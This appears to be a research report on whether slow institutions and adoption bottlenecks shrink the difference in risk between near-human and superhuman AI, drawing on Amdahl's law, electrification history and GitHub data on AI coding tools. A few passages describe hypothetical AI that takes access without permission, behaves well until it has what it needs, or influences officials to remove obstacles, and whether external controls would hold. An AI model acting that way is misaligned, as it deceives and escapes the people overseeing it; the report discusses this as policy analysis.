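# Do Slow Institutions Erase the Difference in Risk Between Near-Human and Superhuman AI?

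## The question and how to measure an answer

New technologies usually take years or decades to change an economy, because firms have to reorganise their work, regulators have to give approval, and somebody has to build the equipment and train the people the technologies depend on. Many economists and computer scientists expect artificial intelligence to follow the same course. Some people conclude that an AI far better than any human would in practice achieve little more than one about as good as a competent professional, since the same slow steps in hospitals, courts and factories would delay both. They apply this reasoning to harm as well as to benefit.

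If they are right, the step from near-human to superhuman AI adds little danger, and a government has no special reason to delay it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give the world time to prepare. Much of the case for waiting depends on later AI progress being more dangerous than earlier progress.

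### Two levels of AI and two gaps

In this report, near-human AI means a system that does most cognitive work about as well as skilled professionals. Superhuman AI means a system that far exceeds the best humans at most cognitive work. A system can also be superhuman in one field and mediocre in others, as chess programs have been for decades.

Forecasters use slightly different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists several. One common survey definition requires only that a machine can do most human jobs as well as a typical human, which is a little below near-human AI. Another requires that a machine match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. That is above near-human AI, though a system could meet it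 without greatly exceeding the best humans.

The impact gap is the difference in practical effect between near-human and superhuman AI in ordinary, permitted use, such as how many more drugs reach patients or how much more a firm produces. The risk gap is the difference in expected harm between them under the same conditions. Compression means that a large difference in capability produces a much smaller difference in practical effect.

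A narrower impact gap does not by itself mean a narrower risk gap. The economist Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks. Production is a chain of tasks limited by its weakest link, so AI has to improve nearly all the links before output rises much, but breaking one link can be enough to cause damage. In Jones's example, an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and nothing else would add only modestly to economic growth, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab without waiting for any firm to reorganise.

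The risk gap could still be narrow. Attacks have weak links of their own. For example, a person who steals the design of a virus still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. And if a near-human system can already break the link in question, a superhuman one adds little, so the gap would be narrow for a reason unrelated to slow institutions. But Jones's argument does rule out inferring the size of one gap from the size of the other. To learn about risk from a case of slow adoption, we need to know what the bottleneck was, whether it brought the results of weaker and stronger systems closer together, and whom it constrained, because a bottleneck that constrains only people who ask for permission is weak evidence about people who do not.

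### Where the delay comes from

The most influential recent account of slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It distinguishes four processes that are often confused. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one of these products or applications. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it can require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and law if the technology is disruptive enough. News about AI is mostly about invention, but most of the delay comes in the later stages.

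Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, then it is deployed in widely used products, and then it has measurable effects on society. They report a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment. The 69-year lag is suspiciously long, and some of it surely comes from the wording of the two questions. The survey also dates from 2023, so it is better evidence that researchers see the two events as separate than of how many years will separate them. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a dangerous capability can have consequences before anybody deploys it widely.

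A bottleneck is a step that limits the speed or size of a result however much the other steps improve. Four kinds matter for AI.

The first kind is regulatory. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, so a company has to satisfy the agency before doctors can rely on its diagnostic device, no matter how capable the software is.

Organisational bottlenecks come from the way people in a firm work together. Much of what a firm knows is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. For example, claims staff at an insurer may know from experience which exceptions to allow. An AI system has to learn such things on the job, and what it learns in one firm may not carry over to the next.

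A technology also needs complementary capital, meaning equipment, skills, data and reorganised work, before it raises productivity. A program that could run an assembly line perfectly is of no use to a factory without robots. Similarly, electric motors raised productivity only after owners had redesigned their factories around them.

The last is physical experiment, such as a drug trial, which has to wait for the drug to act in human bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. The cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic road tests and the tests produced better data. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round could expand on the previous one.

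The four bottlenecks slow different people. Regulation delays people who comply with it. Tacit knowledge makes a firm's work hard for outsiders to do, but much less hard for them to stop. A shortage of robots does not hinder someone whose plan needs only existing computers. But cells grow no faster for a criminal than for a drug company, so the physical bottleneck is the most likely to narrow both gaps, at least where causing harm requires laboratory work.

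### The arithmetic of a fixed bottleneck

Compression has a simple mathematical core. Take a process whose steps follow one another. Let f be the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The whole process then runs faster by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of adding processors to a computer. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which writing a design takes a fifth of a project's time. An AI that writes 20 times as fast speeds up the project by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25.

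Suppose near-human AI does its part of a job 3 times as fast as people do, and superhuman AI does it 100 times as fast, a 33-fold difference. The job takes 100 days without AI, and 50 of those go to something neither system can speed up, such as a legally required waiting period. Near-human AI cuts the other 50 days to about 17, for a total of 67. Superhuman AI cuts them to half a day, for a total of 50.5. The whole job runs 1.5 times as fast with near-human AI and 1.98 times as fast with superhuman AI, so the 33-fold difference shrinks to 1.3-fold.

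| Share of the original time that AI cannot speed up | Whole process with near-human AI | Whole process with superhuman AI | Superhuman relative to near-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.07 times as fast | 1.11 times as fast | 1.04-fold |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.98 | 1.3-fold |
| 10% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 3.7-fold |
| 1% | 2.9 | 50 | 17-fold |
| 0% | 3 | 100 | 33-fold |

The inference is most persuasive in the first two rows. With nine tenths of the time fixed, nobody would notice which of the two systems was at work. The lower rows show how much depends on the exact size of a small fixed share. A fixed tenth still removes most of the difference, but reducing it to a hundredth restores much of it. Anyone applying the inference to a given field therefore needs a decent estimate of the fixed share there, not just evidence that bottlenecks exist.

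Amdahl's law also rests on assumptions that may fail, and they fail mostly in one direction.

The calculation gives both systems the same fixed share. Suppose instead that superhuman AI finds a way to run the 50-day step in 25 days, perhaps with a better test that settles the matter sooner. The job then takes 25.5 days against 67 for near-human AI, and the advantage doubles from 1.3-fold to 2.6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this possibility into a model of AI research. Human researchers set a ceiling on how much research the economy can do, however much computing power it has, and the ceiling depends on how capable the AI is:

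ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

L stands for human labour, α for AI capability on a scale that ends at one, and σ for how easily one task can substitute for another. When σ is one half, raising α from 0.5 to 0.75 quadruples the ceiling. But in the model, research approaches the ceiling only as computing power grows.

Amdahl's law also describes a single job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to work that people do with AI agents, contrasts it with Gustafson's law, under which extra capacity can go into doing more jobs in the same time instead of finishing one job sooner. A laboratory that cannot shorten a trial may still be able to run twenty at once. This matters at least as much for risk, because an attacker who cannot speed up any single attempt may be able to make thousands. *Between Spark and Silicon* itself points out that real workflows are not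 strictly serial. The formula also measures only time, so it does not account for results that a near-human system would never reach.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives a formal model of the compression claim. In this model, mandatory approvals do more than dilute the advantage of the most intelligent agents, because they slow those agents most.

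Economists have a version of the same idea for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as a combination of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. In its simplest form,

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below one,

where Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and σ again says how well tasks substitute for each other. If every task but one had infinite output, the total would still equal the output of the one that remained. With σ at one half and two tasks, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), which has the same shape as Amdahl's law.

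They also estimate, from the history of US business since 1950, that the country would have lost 87% of its productivity growth if machines had kept improving at their historical pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The weak links limited the gains from better machines at the same tasks, and most of the growth came from machines taking on more tasks. The estimate is rough, because they dated the automation of tasks by querying ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic". If it is even roughly right, a superhuman system should add little to output by doing the tasks of near-human AI faster and better, but it could add a great deal by taking over tasks that near-human AI has to leave to people.

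In the paper's forecasts, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of business as a whole. If the whole economy starts to automate the way the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) notes that Jones expects a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term, even though he accepts that AI capabilities will go on growing very rapidly.

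### Will the bottlenecks stay fixed?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that slow institutions will, for practical purposes, erase the difference in risk between near-human and superhuman AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, at the pace that people, organisations and institutions change, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. Part of their evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most of these still use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that practice lags far behind invention where mistakes can do serious harm.

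They also argue that AI is dangerous because of its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and that intelligence matters only so far as it leads to power. They expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely and want society to prevent capability from turning into power through audits, monitoring, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. They also doubt that there is much room to improve on human performance in many important tasks. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interest. This second argument is separate from compression. If they are right, the gap in capability is itself small, so there is less for bottlenecks to narrow. Experiments can test this argument directly.

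In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to making the inference about risk. They write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They add that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They conclude that people need to worry less about the speed of development.

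Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that superhuman AI would be no more dangerous than near-human AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, leave military AI out of their analysis, and limit how far ahead they look. They call catastrophe from misaligned systems, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, a speculative risk. This is partly because a system has to prove reliable on minor tasks before people trust it with important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. This argument extends the logic of slow adoption to misalignment, and it works for a system that has only the access people grant it. A system that takes access without permission, or behaves well until it has what it needs, is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this kind of deception and treat it as an engineering problem, because AI also helps people detect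 deception.

The AI Futures Project takes the opposing view. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published the same month, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon far surpassing humans. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that the 50 applications come from unusually cautious institutions, whereas the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any hospital deciding to introduce it. That figure doesn't measure what happened to their patients, so it is good evidence about adoption but weak evidence about effects. It does show that doctors can start using a general-purpose tool without the kind of committee review that would have delayed a specialised one for years.

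Two of their other points bear more directly on superhuman AI. The first is that the adopters who matter most in their scenario are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so the ordinary obstacles hardly apply to them, and a company with a superintelligent system could use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Second, they deny that the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show how long such development must take. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and if future AI learns as much from as little experience, experiments will be less of a bottleneck. They concede that industry is harder, because somebody has to build the robots and refit the factories, but they do not consider this insurmountable.

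In terms of Amdahl's law, the two camps disagree mainly about the fixed share. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is large and that AI can't reduce it, while *AI 2027* predicts that a sufficiently capable system will.

Late in 2025, members of both camps co-wrote an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives, which they define as systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, automating one part of a process makes another part the bottleneck, and people move to the work that remains. They also agreed that strong AGI, if built and deployed within the next decade, would not be a normal technology, because it would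 also be better than people at moving to the remaining work.

That is a substantial concession on the inference being tested. Strong AGI is close to the border between near-human and superhuman AI, and both camps accept that crossing that border quickly would break the pattern of slow diffusion. It would therefore be unfair to cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that capability makes no difference at any level.

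The two sides also agree less than they seem to, because they expect strong AGI to arrive by different routes. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its surroundings. They do not think a laboratory can produce it by scaling up language models. It would need long interaction with the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. If it came within a decade anyway, they say, their framework would have failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought that outcome more likely than not. Their median dates for strong AGI were then 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. Their later revisions concern the speed of events more than the argument. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Kokotajlo moved one median date forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. That date was for the point at which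 an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group judged that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted.

The joint essay shows more agreement on misalignment than the earlier exchange would suggest. All five agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as intended, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of critical infrastructure. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls outside the model to keep helping as systems grow stronger, while the other three expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They therefore still disagree about the risk gap, despite agreeing about slow diffusion.

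In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the newest statement from the normal-technology side. They keep the central thesis that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will. They also hold that advanced AI is a transformative technology with broad potential benefits, that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and that alignment is only one of many defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research.

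Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the bottlenecks seriously. People high on only the first axis assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics in this group. People high on only the second treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want to be high on both, and they use medicine as an example. A sceptic can answer the claim that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases by pointing out that clinical trials take years. They think this answer is correct and that the discussion should start there, by asking whether drug testing could be faster.

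A reform of that sort would change these results even if AI did nothing to bring it about. If a government cut the fixed part of the 100-day job from 50 days to 25, near-human AI would finish in about 42 days and superhuman AI in 25.5. Both would finish sooner than before, and superhuman AI's speed advantage would grow from 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold.

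## Electric motors and computers: why productivity lagged by decades

The fixed share of a job can also fall when people rebuild the workplace around a new technology. American factory owners took about forty years to do this with the electric motor. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made their experience the standard example of slow diffusion.

David measures the delay from the light bulb in 1879 and the first central power stations in 1881. In 1899, electric light reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took roughly two more decades to pass 50%. Electrification barely raised manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s.

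### Shafts, belts and buildings

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work, and that all the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. A breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire plant.

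Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else, so one motor might drive more than a thousand looms through the old shafts. This was reasonable because the shafts were already there and people knew how to maintain them.

In the 1890s, engineers began to divide the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a much shorter shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, allowed one department to work overtime while the rest of the factory stood still. Unit drive put a motor on every machine, which made the shafts unnecessary. Owners could then place machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the roof no longer had to carry the shafting. They could also alter one section without shutting down the others.

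By 1904, most engineers expected unit drive to replace group drive for nearly all large tools, but group drive still had defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine turned its old line shafts with electricity until 1962. David's explanation is mostly economic. A steam-powered plant that still worked was worth keeping, so the best electric factories appeared first in growing industries that were building new plants anyway, such as tobacco and metal goods. Elsewhere, owners added motors to their existing equipment and paid for both. Few architects and engineers knew how to design the new factories, and they learned one site at a time.

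David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, also point to the price of power, which fell substantially only after 1914–17, as large regional utilities replaced generators inside individual plants. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave owners a reason to build. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which measures output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

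Electricity was probably not the only cause of the acceleration in productivity. David estimates that growth in motor capacity statistically accounts for about half of it, though nobody can say exactly how much was due to the motor. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer.

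This bottleneck mainly constrained owners of existing factories. A company starting from scratch could avoid much of it decades earlier. In 1897, for example, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six separate wings, a layout that belts from a single engine could hardly have powered.

### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives the figures behind this remark. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Output per hour of work grew by 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, more than two percentage points below its 1950–72 rate.

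At the start of 2000, David reported that labour productivity growth had picked up since 1997 and that output per hour was again rising by about 2% a year. This fit David's 1990 argument, which compared the computer's position to that of electricity in 1900, about twenty years after the decisive inventions and with most of the productivity gains still to come.

One well-timed recovery is weak evidence for a general law. The slow adoption of microprocessors also cannot have caused the productivity slowdown, which began before microprocessors existed. At most, it can explain why computers did not make up for the slowdown sooner.

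Productivity lagged partly because computers were a small part of the economy. David cites a calculation by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987–93. The country's stocks of computer hardware and software, adjusted for quality, grew by about 17% and 15% a year, but the income from them was only about 0.9% and 0.7% of national output. Multiplying growth by share gives a contribution of about 0.26 percentage points a year. Even if the machines had improved twice as fast, they would have added only another quarter of a point. David accepted the arithmetic but thought it left the collapse in total factor productivity unexplained.

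David also saw one reason why computers might take longer than motors. Old factory buildings wear out, and their owners then have to build new ones. A firm's files and procedures do not wear out in the same way, so age never forces anyone to redesign them.

### The productivity J-curve

Mismeasurement may explain part of the lag. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that standard measures first understate and later overstate a major new technology's effect on productivity.

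When a firm buys computers, statisticians record the purchase as investment. But the firm also pays people to redesign its work, train staff and teach customers to order online. This effort creates a lasting asset, which economists call intangible capital, yet most of the spending appears in the accounts as an ordinary running cost. For a while the firm uses as much labour as before and sells less, so its measured productivity falls. Later, the reorganised firm sells more, and because statisticians never recorded the intangible capital, they attribute its contribution to higher productivity.

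Take a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In the second year, 20 of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around new software. From the third year on, all 100 make goods again and the firm sells 114 units a year. Suppose 10 of the extra 14 units come from the software and the other 4 are the yearly return on the labour that went into reorganising.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Goods sold | Measured productivity | True productivity |
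|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 onwards | 100 | 0 | 114 | 1.14 | 1.10 |

An economist who looked at this firm in the second year would conclude that the software had done harm, and in the third year would overrate it. Plotted over time, the economist's error dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in growth rates:

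g* − g = Σⱼ (λⱼ/zⱼ − 1) × (zⱼIⱼ/Y) × (g_Iⱼ − g_K)

Here g* is the true growth of total factor productivity and g is the measured growth. The sum runs over types of capital, such as computers or software. The ratio λ/z is the value a firm gains for each dollar of recorded investment, including the value of the unrecorded work that goes with it. If each dollar spent on computers comes with two dollars' worth of unrecorded training and redesign, λ/z is 3. The second factor is recorded investment as a share of output, and the third is how much faster that investment is growing than the capital stock.

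Suppose λ/z is 3, investment in computers is 2% of output and grows by 30% a year, and the capital stock grows by 10%. Measured growth is then too low by (3 − 1) × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.8 percentage points a year. If investment later grows by 5% and the capital stock by 15%, with the other values unchanged, measured growth is 0.4 points too high. When the two rates are equal, the error is zero, however much firms still spend on training.

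Nobody can observe λ/z directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If investors value a firm at much more than its recorded assets, the excess may reflect hidden assets. They find that each dollar of recorded research and development capital is associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. However, share prices also reflect monopoly profits and optimism, which would make the estimate of hidden capital too high.

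After correcting for research, software and hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the level of US total factor productivity 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. If the gap built up from 1961, when their data begin, it grew by an average of a little over a quarter of a percentage point a year. The slowdown that prompted Solow's remark was about 1.4 points a year, so most of it was real rather than a measurement error.

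The J-curve suggests that weak productivity figures early in a technology's life may mean either that the technology does little or that firms are still building what it needs. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much a more capable system would add. Even a large measurement error wouldn't show that the technology is valuable, because the size of the error depends on how much firms spend on reorganising, and they can spend a great deal on reorganising around a mediocre technology.

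### How long technologies take to arrive

People may remember motors and computers because they spread slowly, but several economists have measured diffusion more systematically. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the list to 25 technologies, in 139 countries, and found an average lag of 42 years. The lags at the slow end of their estimates were about ten times those at the fast end.

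Comin and Mestieri start from the observation that use of a technology, such as telephone lines relative to the size of the economy, grows along a similar curve in most countries. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means less intensive use. They found that poor countries have been catching up in arrival times but falling further behind in intensity, which in non-Western countries averages 47% of the Western level. A technology can therefore arrive in a country and still have a modest effect there for a long time.

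Newer technologies arrive sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, added recent digital and renewable-energy technologies, for a total of 31. The average lag is 41 years overall, but it falls from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, similarly found that differences in use between countries have shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

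Some of the fall to 15 years is probably an artefact. A technology invented after 2000 can't yet show a 40-year lag, so the recent figures may leave out the slowest adopters. The trend is still hard to dismiss, because Comin and Hobijn also found faster adoption of newer technologies in a sample that ended earlier.

These averages are not forecasts for AI in a rich country, because they include the world's poorest countries and measure when a technology arrives, which may be long before or after it pays off. They are even less useful for assessing the risk gap, since the first dangerous user of a technology may act decades before the average country adopts it.

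### Better motors in old factories and new ones

Almost all of this evidence compares having a technology with not having it. To judge whether slow institutions erase the difference in risk between near-human and superhuman AI, we would need to compare weaker and stronger versions of the same technology facing the same obstacles. A country's 42-year wait for the telephone shows that obstacles exist, but not whether they would have made a good telephone network worth hardly more than a poor one.

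Comin and Mestieri come closest in their theoretical model, where every technology keeps improving through successive versions. The productivity of a version is

Z = e^(στ + γv),

where τ is the year in which somebody invented the technology, v is the year in which the version appeared, γ is the rate at which later versions improve on earlier ones, and σ is an extra advantage of more recently invented technologies. A country with a lag of D years uses the best version from D years ago. If γ is 2% a year, a version that is ten years newer is 22% more productive, and it is 22% more productive in every country, however late it arrives. In this model, slow diffusion postpones the advantage of the better version without shrinking it.

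That is an assumption of the model, so it proves nothing about real versions. But it does separate two cases that people making this inference tend to confuse. In the 100-day job, a fixed waiting period reduced the difference between two systems because the benefit was speed. If the benefit is a better product, an equal wait for both systems delays the difference without reducing it.

Devine's figures for what factory owners gained at different stages of electrification allow a comparison between versions of the technology. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25%. Fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of total cost. Everything involved in driving the machinery, including the shafts, the belts and the people who oiled them, came to less than 10% of total cost and probably nearer 5%. Even a perfect motor that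 ran on free electricity would therefore have saved an owner at most 5 to 10%, as long as the rest of the factory stayed the same.

This is an almost pure case of compression. The motor could not affect nine tenths or more of the cost, so an excellent motor and an adequate one were nearly interchangeable.

Results were different in redesigned factories. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive had often raised output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Devine attributes such gains mainly to unit drive, which let materials flow through the plant in a sensible order. A manager at the Baldwin Locomotive Works said electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

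These reports are limited evidence because they came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, some of whom were describing their success to fellow engineers, and there was no comparison group. Unit drive used many more motors, which were not individually more powerful but had a total capacity often five to seven times that of one shared motor. Group drive had also made some redesign possible, as the wings of the Keating factory show, so the versions weren't sharply distinct.

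Still, the contrast is far too large to come entirely from flattering reports. The same bottleneck made the quality of electric drive almost irrelevant in one kind of factory and very important in another. Unit drive also made the old shafts unnecessary, which a more efficient motor turning those shafts could never have done. In terms of Amdahl's law, unit drive reduced the fixed share as well as speeding up the rest.

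If AI follows this pattern, near-human and superhuman systems will have similar effects in a firm that adds either one to an unchanged process. Their effects will differ where the superhuman system makes possible a way of working that the near-human one cannot support, such as running a department without staff to check and correct the AI's work. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much redesign near-human AI already allows. If it allows nearly all the redesign that superhuman AI would, then superhuman AI will add little, like a slightly better motor in a factory where each machine already has its own.

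The length of the delay is harder to apply to AI. People had to design the new factories for electric motors, train the workers, and reorganise the firms that bought computers in the 1980s, whereas an AI system might do some of that work itself. An owner's decision to scrap a working plant also depends on the expected gain, so a sufficiently better technology can shorten the delay. But the history of unit drive suggests that the gain may have to be very large. Manufacturers were reporting 20 to 30% more output in 1901, and most owners still waited until power was cheap and they had some other reason to build.

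## AI in offices and software firms, 2022 to 2026

In software development, unlike in most of the history of motors, weaker and stronger versions of a technology can be compared against the same obstacles. Programmers adopted AI early, and code-hosting sites record what each of them did every week. In 2022 the leading tool completed a line or a short block of code while the programmer typed. The management scholar Ethan Mollick judged in *The Overhang* (2026) that by September 2026 the newest models could reliably do weeks of human work when people guided them properly. If institutions erase most of the difference between levels of capability, programmers with the newer tools should not have finished much more software than programmers with the old ones.

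### From lines of code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. It separates three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, available from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, arrived in early 2025 and edit whole files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents followed a few months later and work alone on a task the developer assigns, then return a finished proposal.

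Developers tend to adopt a tool when they are busy, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their activity changed over the next 30 weeks. They used the earlier date because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI privately. They measured activity mainly in commits, which are saved bundles of related changes. As a check, they ran the same analysis on Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of the measured effect of AI may therefore still come from busy people trying new tools.

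Five to seven months after adoption, autocomplete had raised weekly commits by 36% and interactive agents by 109%. Autonomous agents added commits equal to 34% of a developer's earlier output, bringing the total increase to about 180%. Releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30% in total, 10% with autocomplete and 20% with interactive agents.

The two totals cover slightly different tools, because autonomous agents cannot publish releases and so have no estimate for them. The table leaves out autonomous agents and compares developers who have only autocomplete with developers who also have interactive agents. It adds the separate estimates together, as Demirer and colleagues do.

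| Weekly output, relative to no AI | Autocomplete | Autocomplete and interactive agents | Second relative to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 times | 10.7 times | 3.3-fold |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.2-fold |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.8-fold |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.6-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2-fold |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2-fold |

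The difference in effect between the two levels of capability is much smaller here, but it does not vanish, since interactive agents raised releases by about twice as much as autocomplete had.

The release figures are the least reliable in the study. They cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample. The 20% average also combines different results for different tools. Users of Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's own interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero, with wide margins of error. Claude Code may have attracted more skilled programmers. A count of releases also gives a major new version and a small repair equal weight, so it would miss any improvement in what each release contained.

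The difference in commits is better supported. Autocomplete's adopters were initially about three times as active as the later adopters, and active developers gain less from AI, which could have exaggerated the progress between generations. But among the most active quarter of developers in each group, commits still rose 21% with autocomplete and 62% with interactive agents.

### Where the extra code went

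Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a version of the weak-link model. At each step, people combine what comes from the step before with effort of their own. If the previous step's output rises by a factor A, the output of the next step rises by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a step's output depends on the material it receives, and σ measures how easily that material can replace human effort. Values of 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ fit the autocomplete data best, so extra code is a poor substitute for integrating and checking it.

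With these values, the 3.3-fold rise in lines of code under autocomplete should raise releases by 9.1%, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. If a tool wrote infinitely many lines, applying the formula once for each of the five later steps would give a rise in releases of 9.45%. A tool that only writes code had therefore achieved nearly all of its possible effect by 2022, and an infinitely productive successor would have added about a third of a percentage point.

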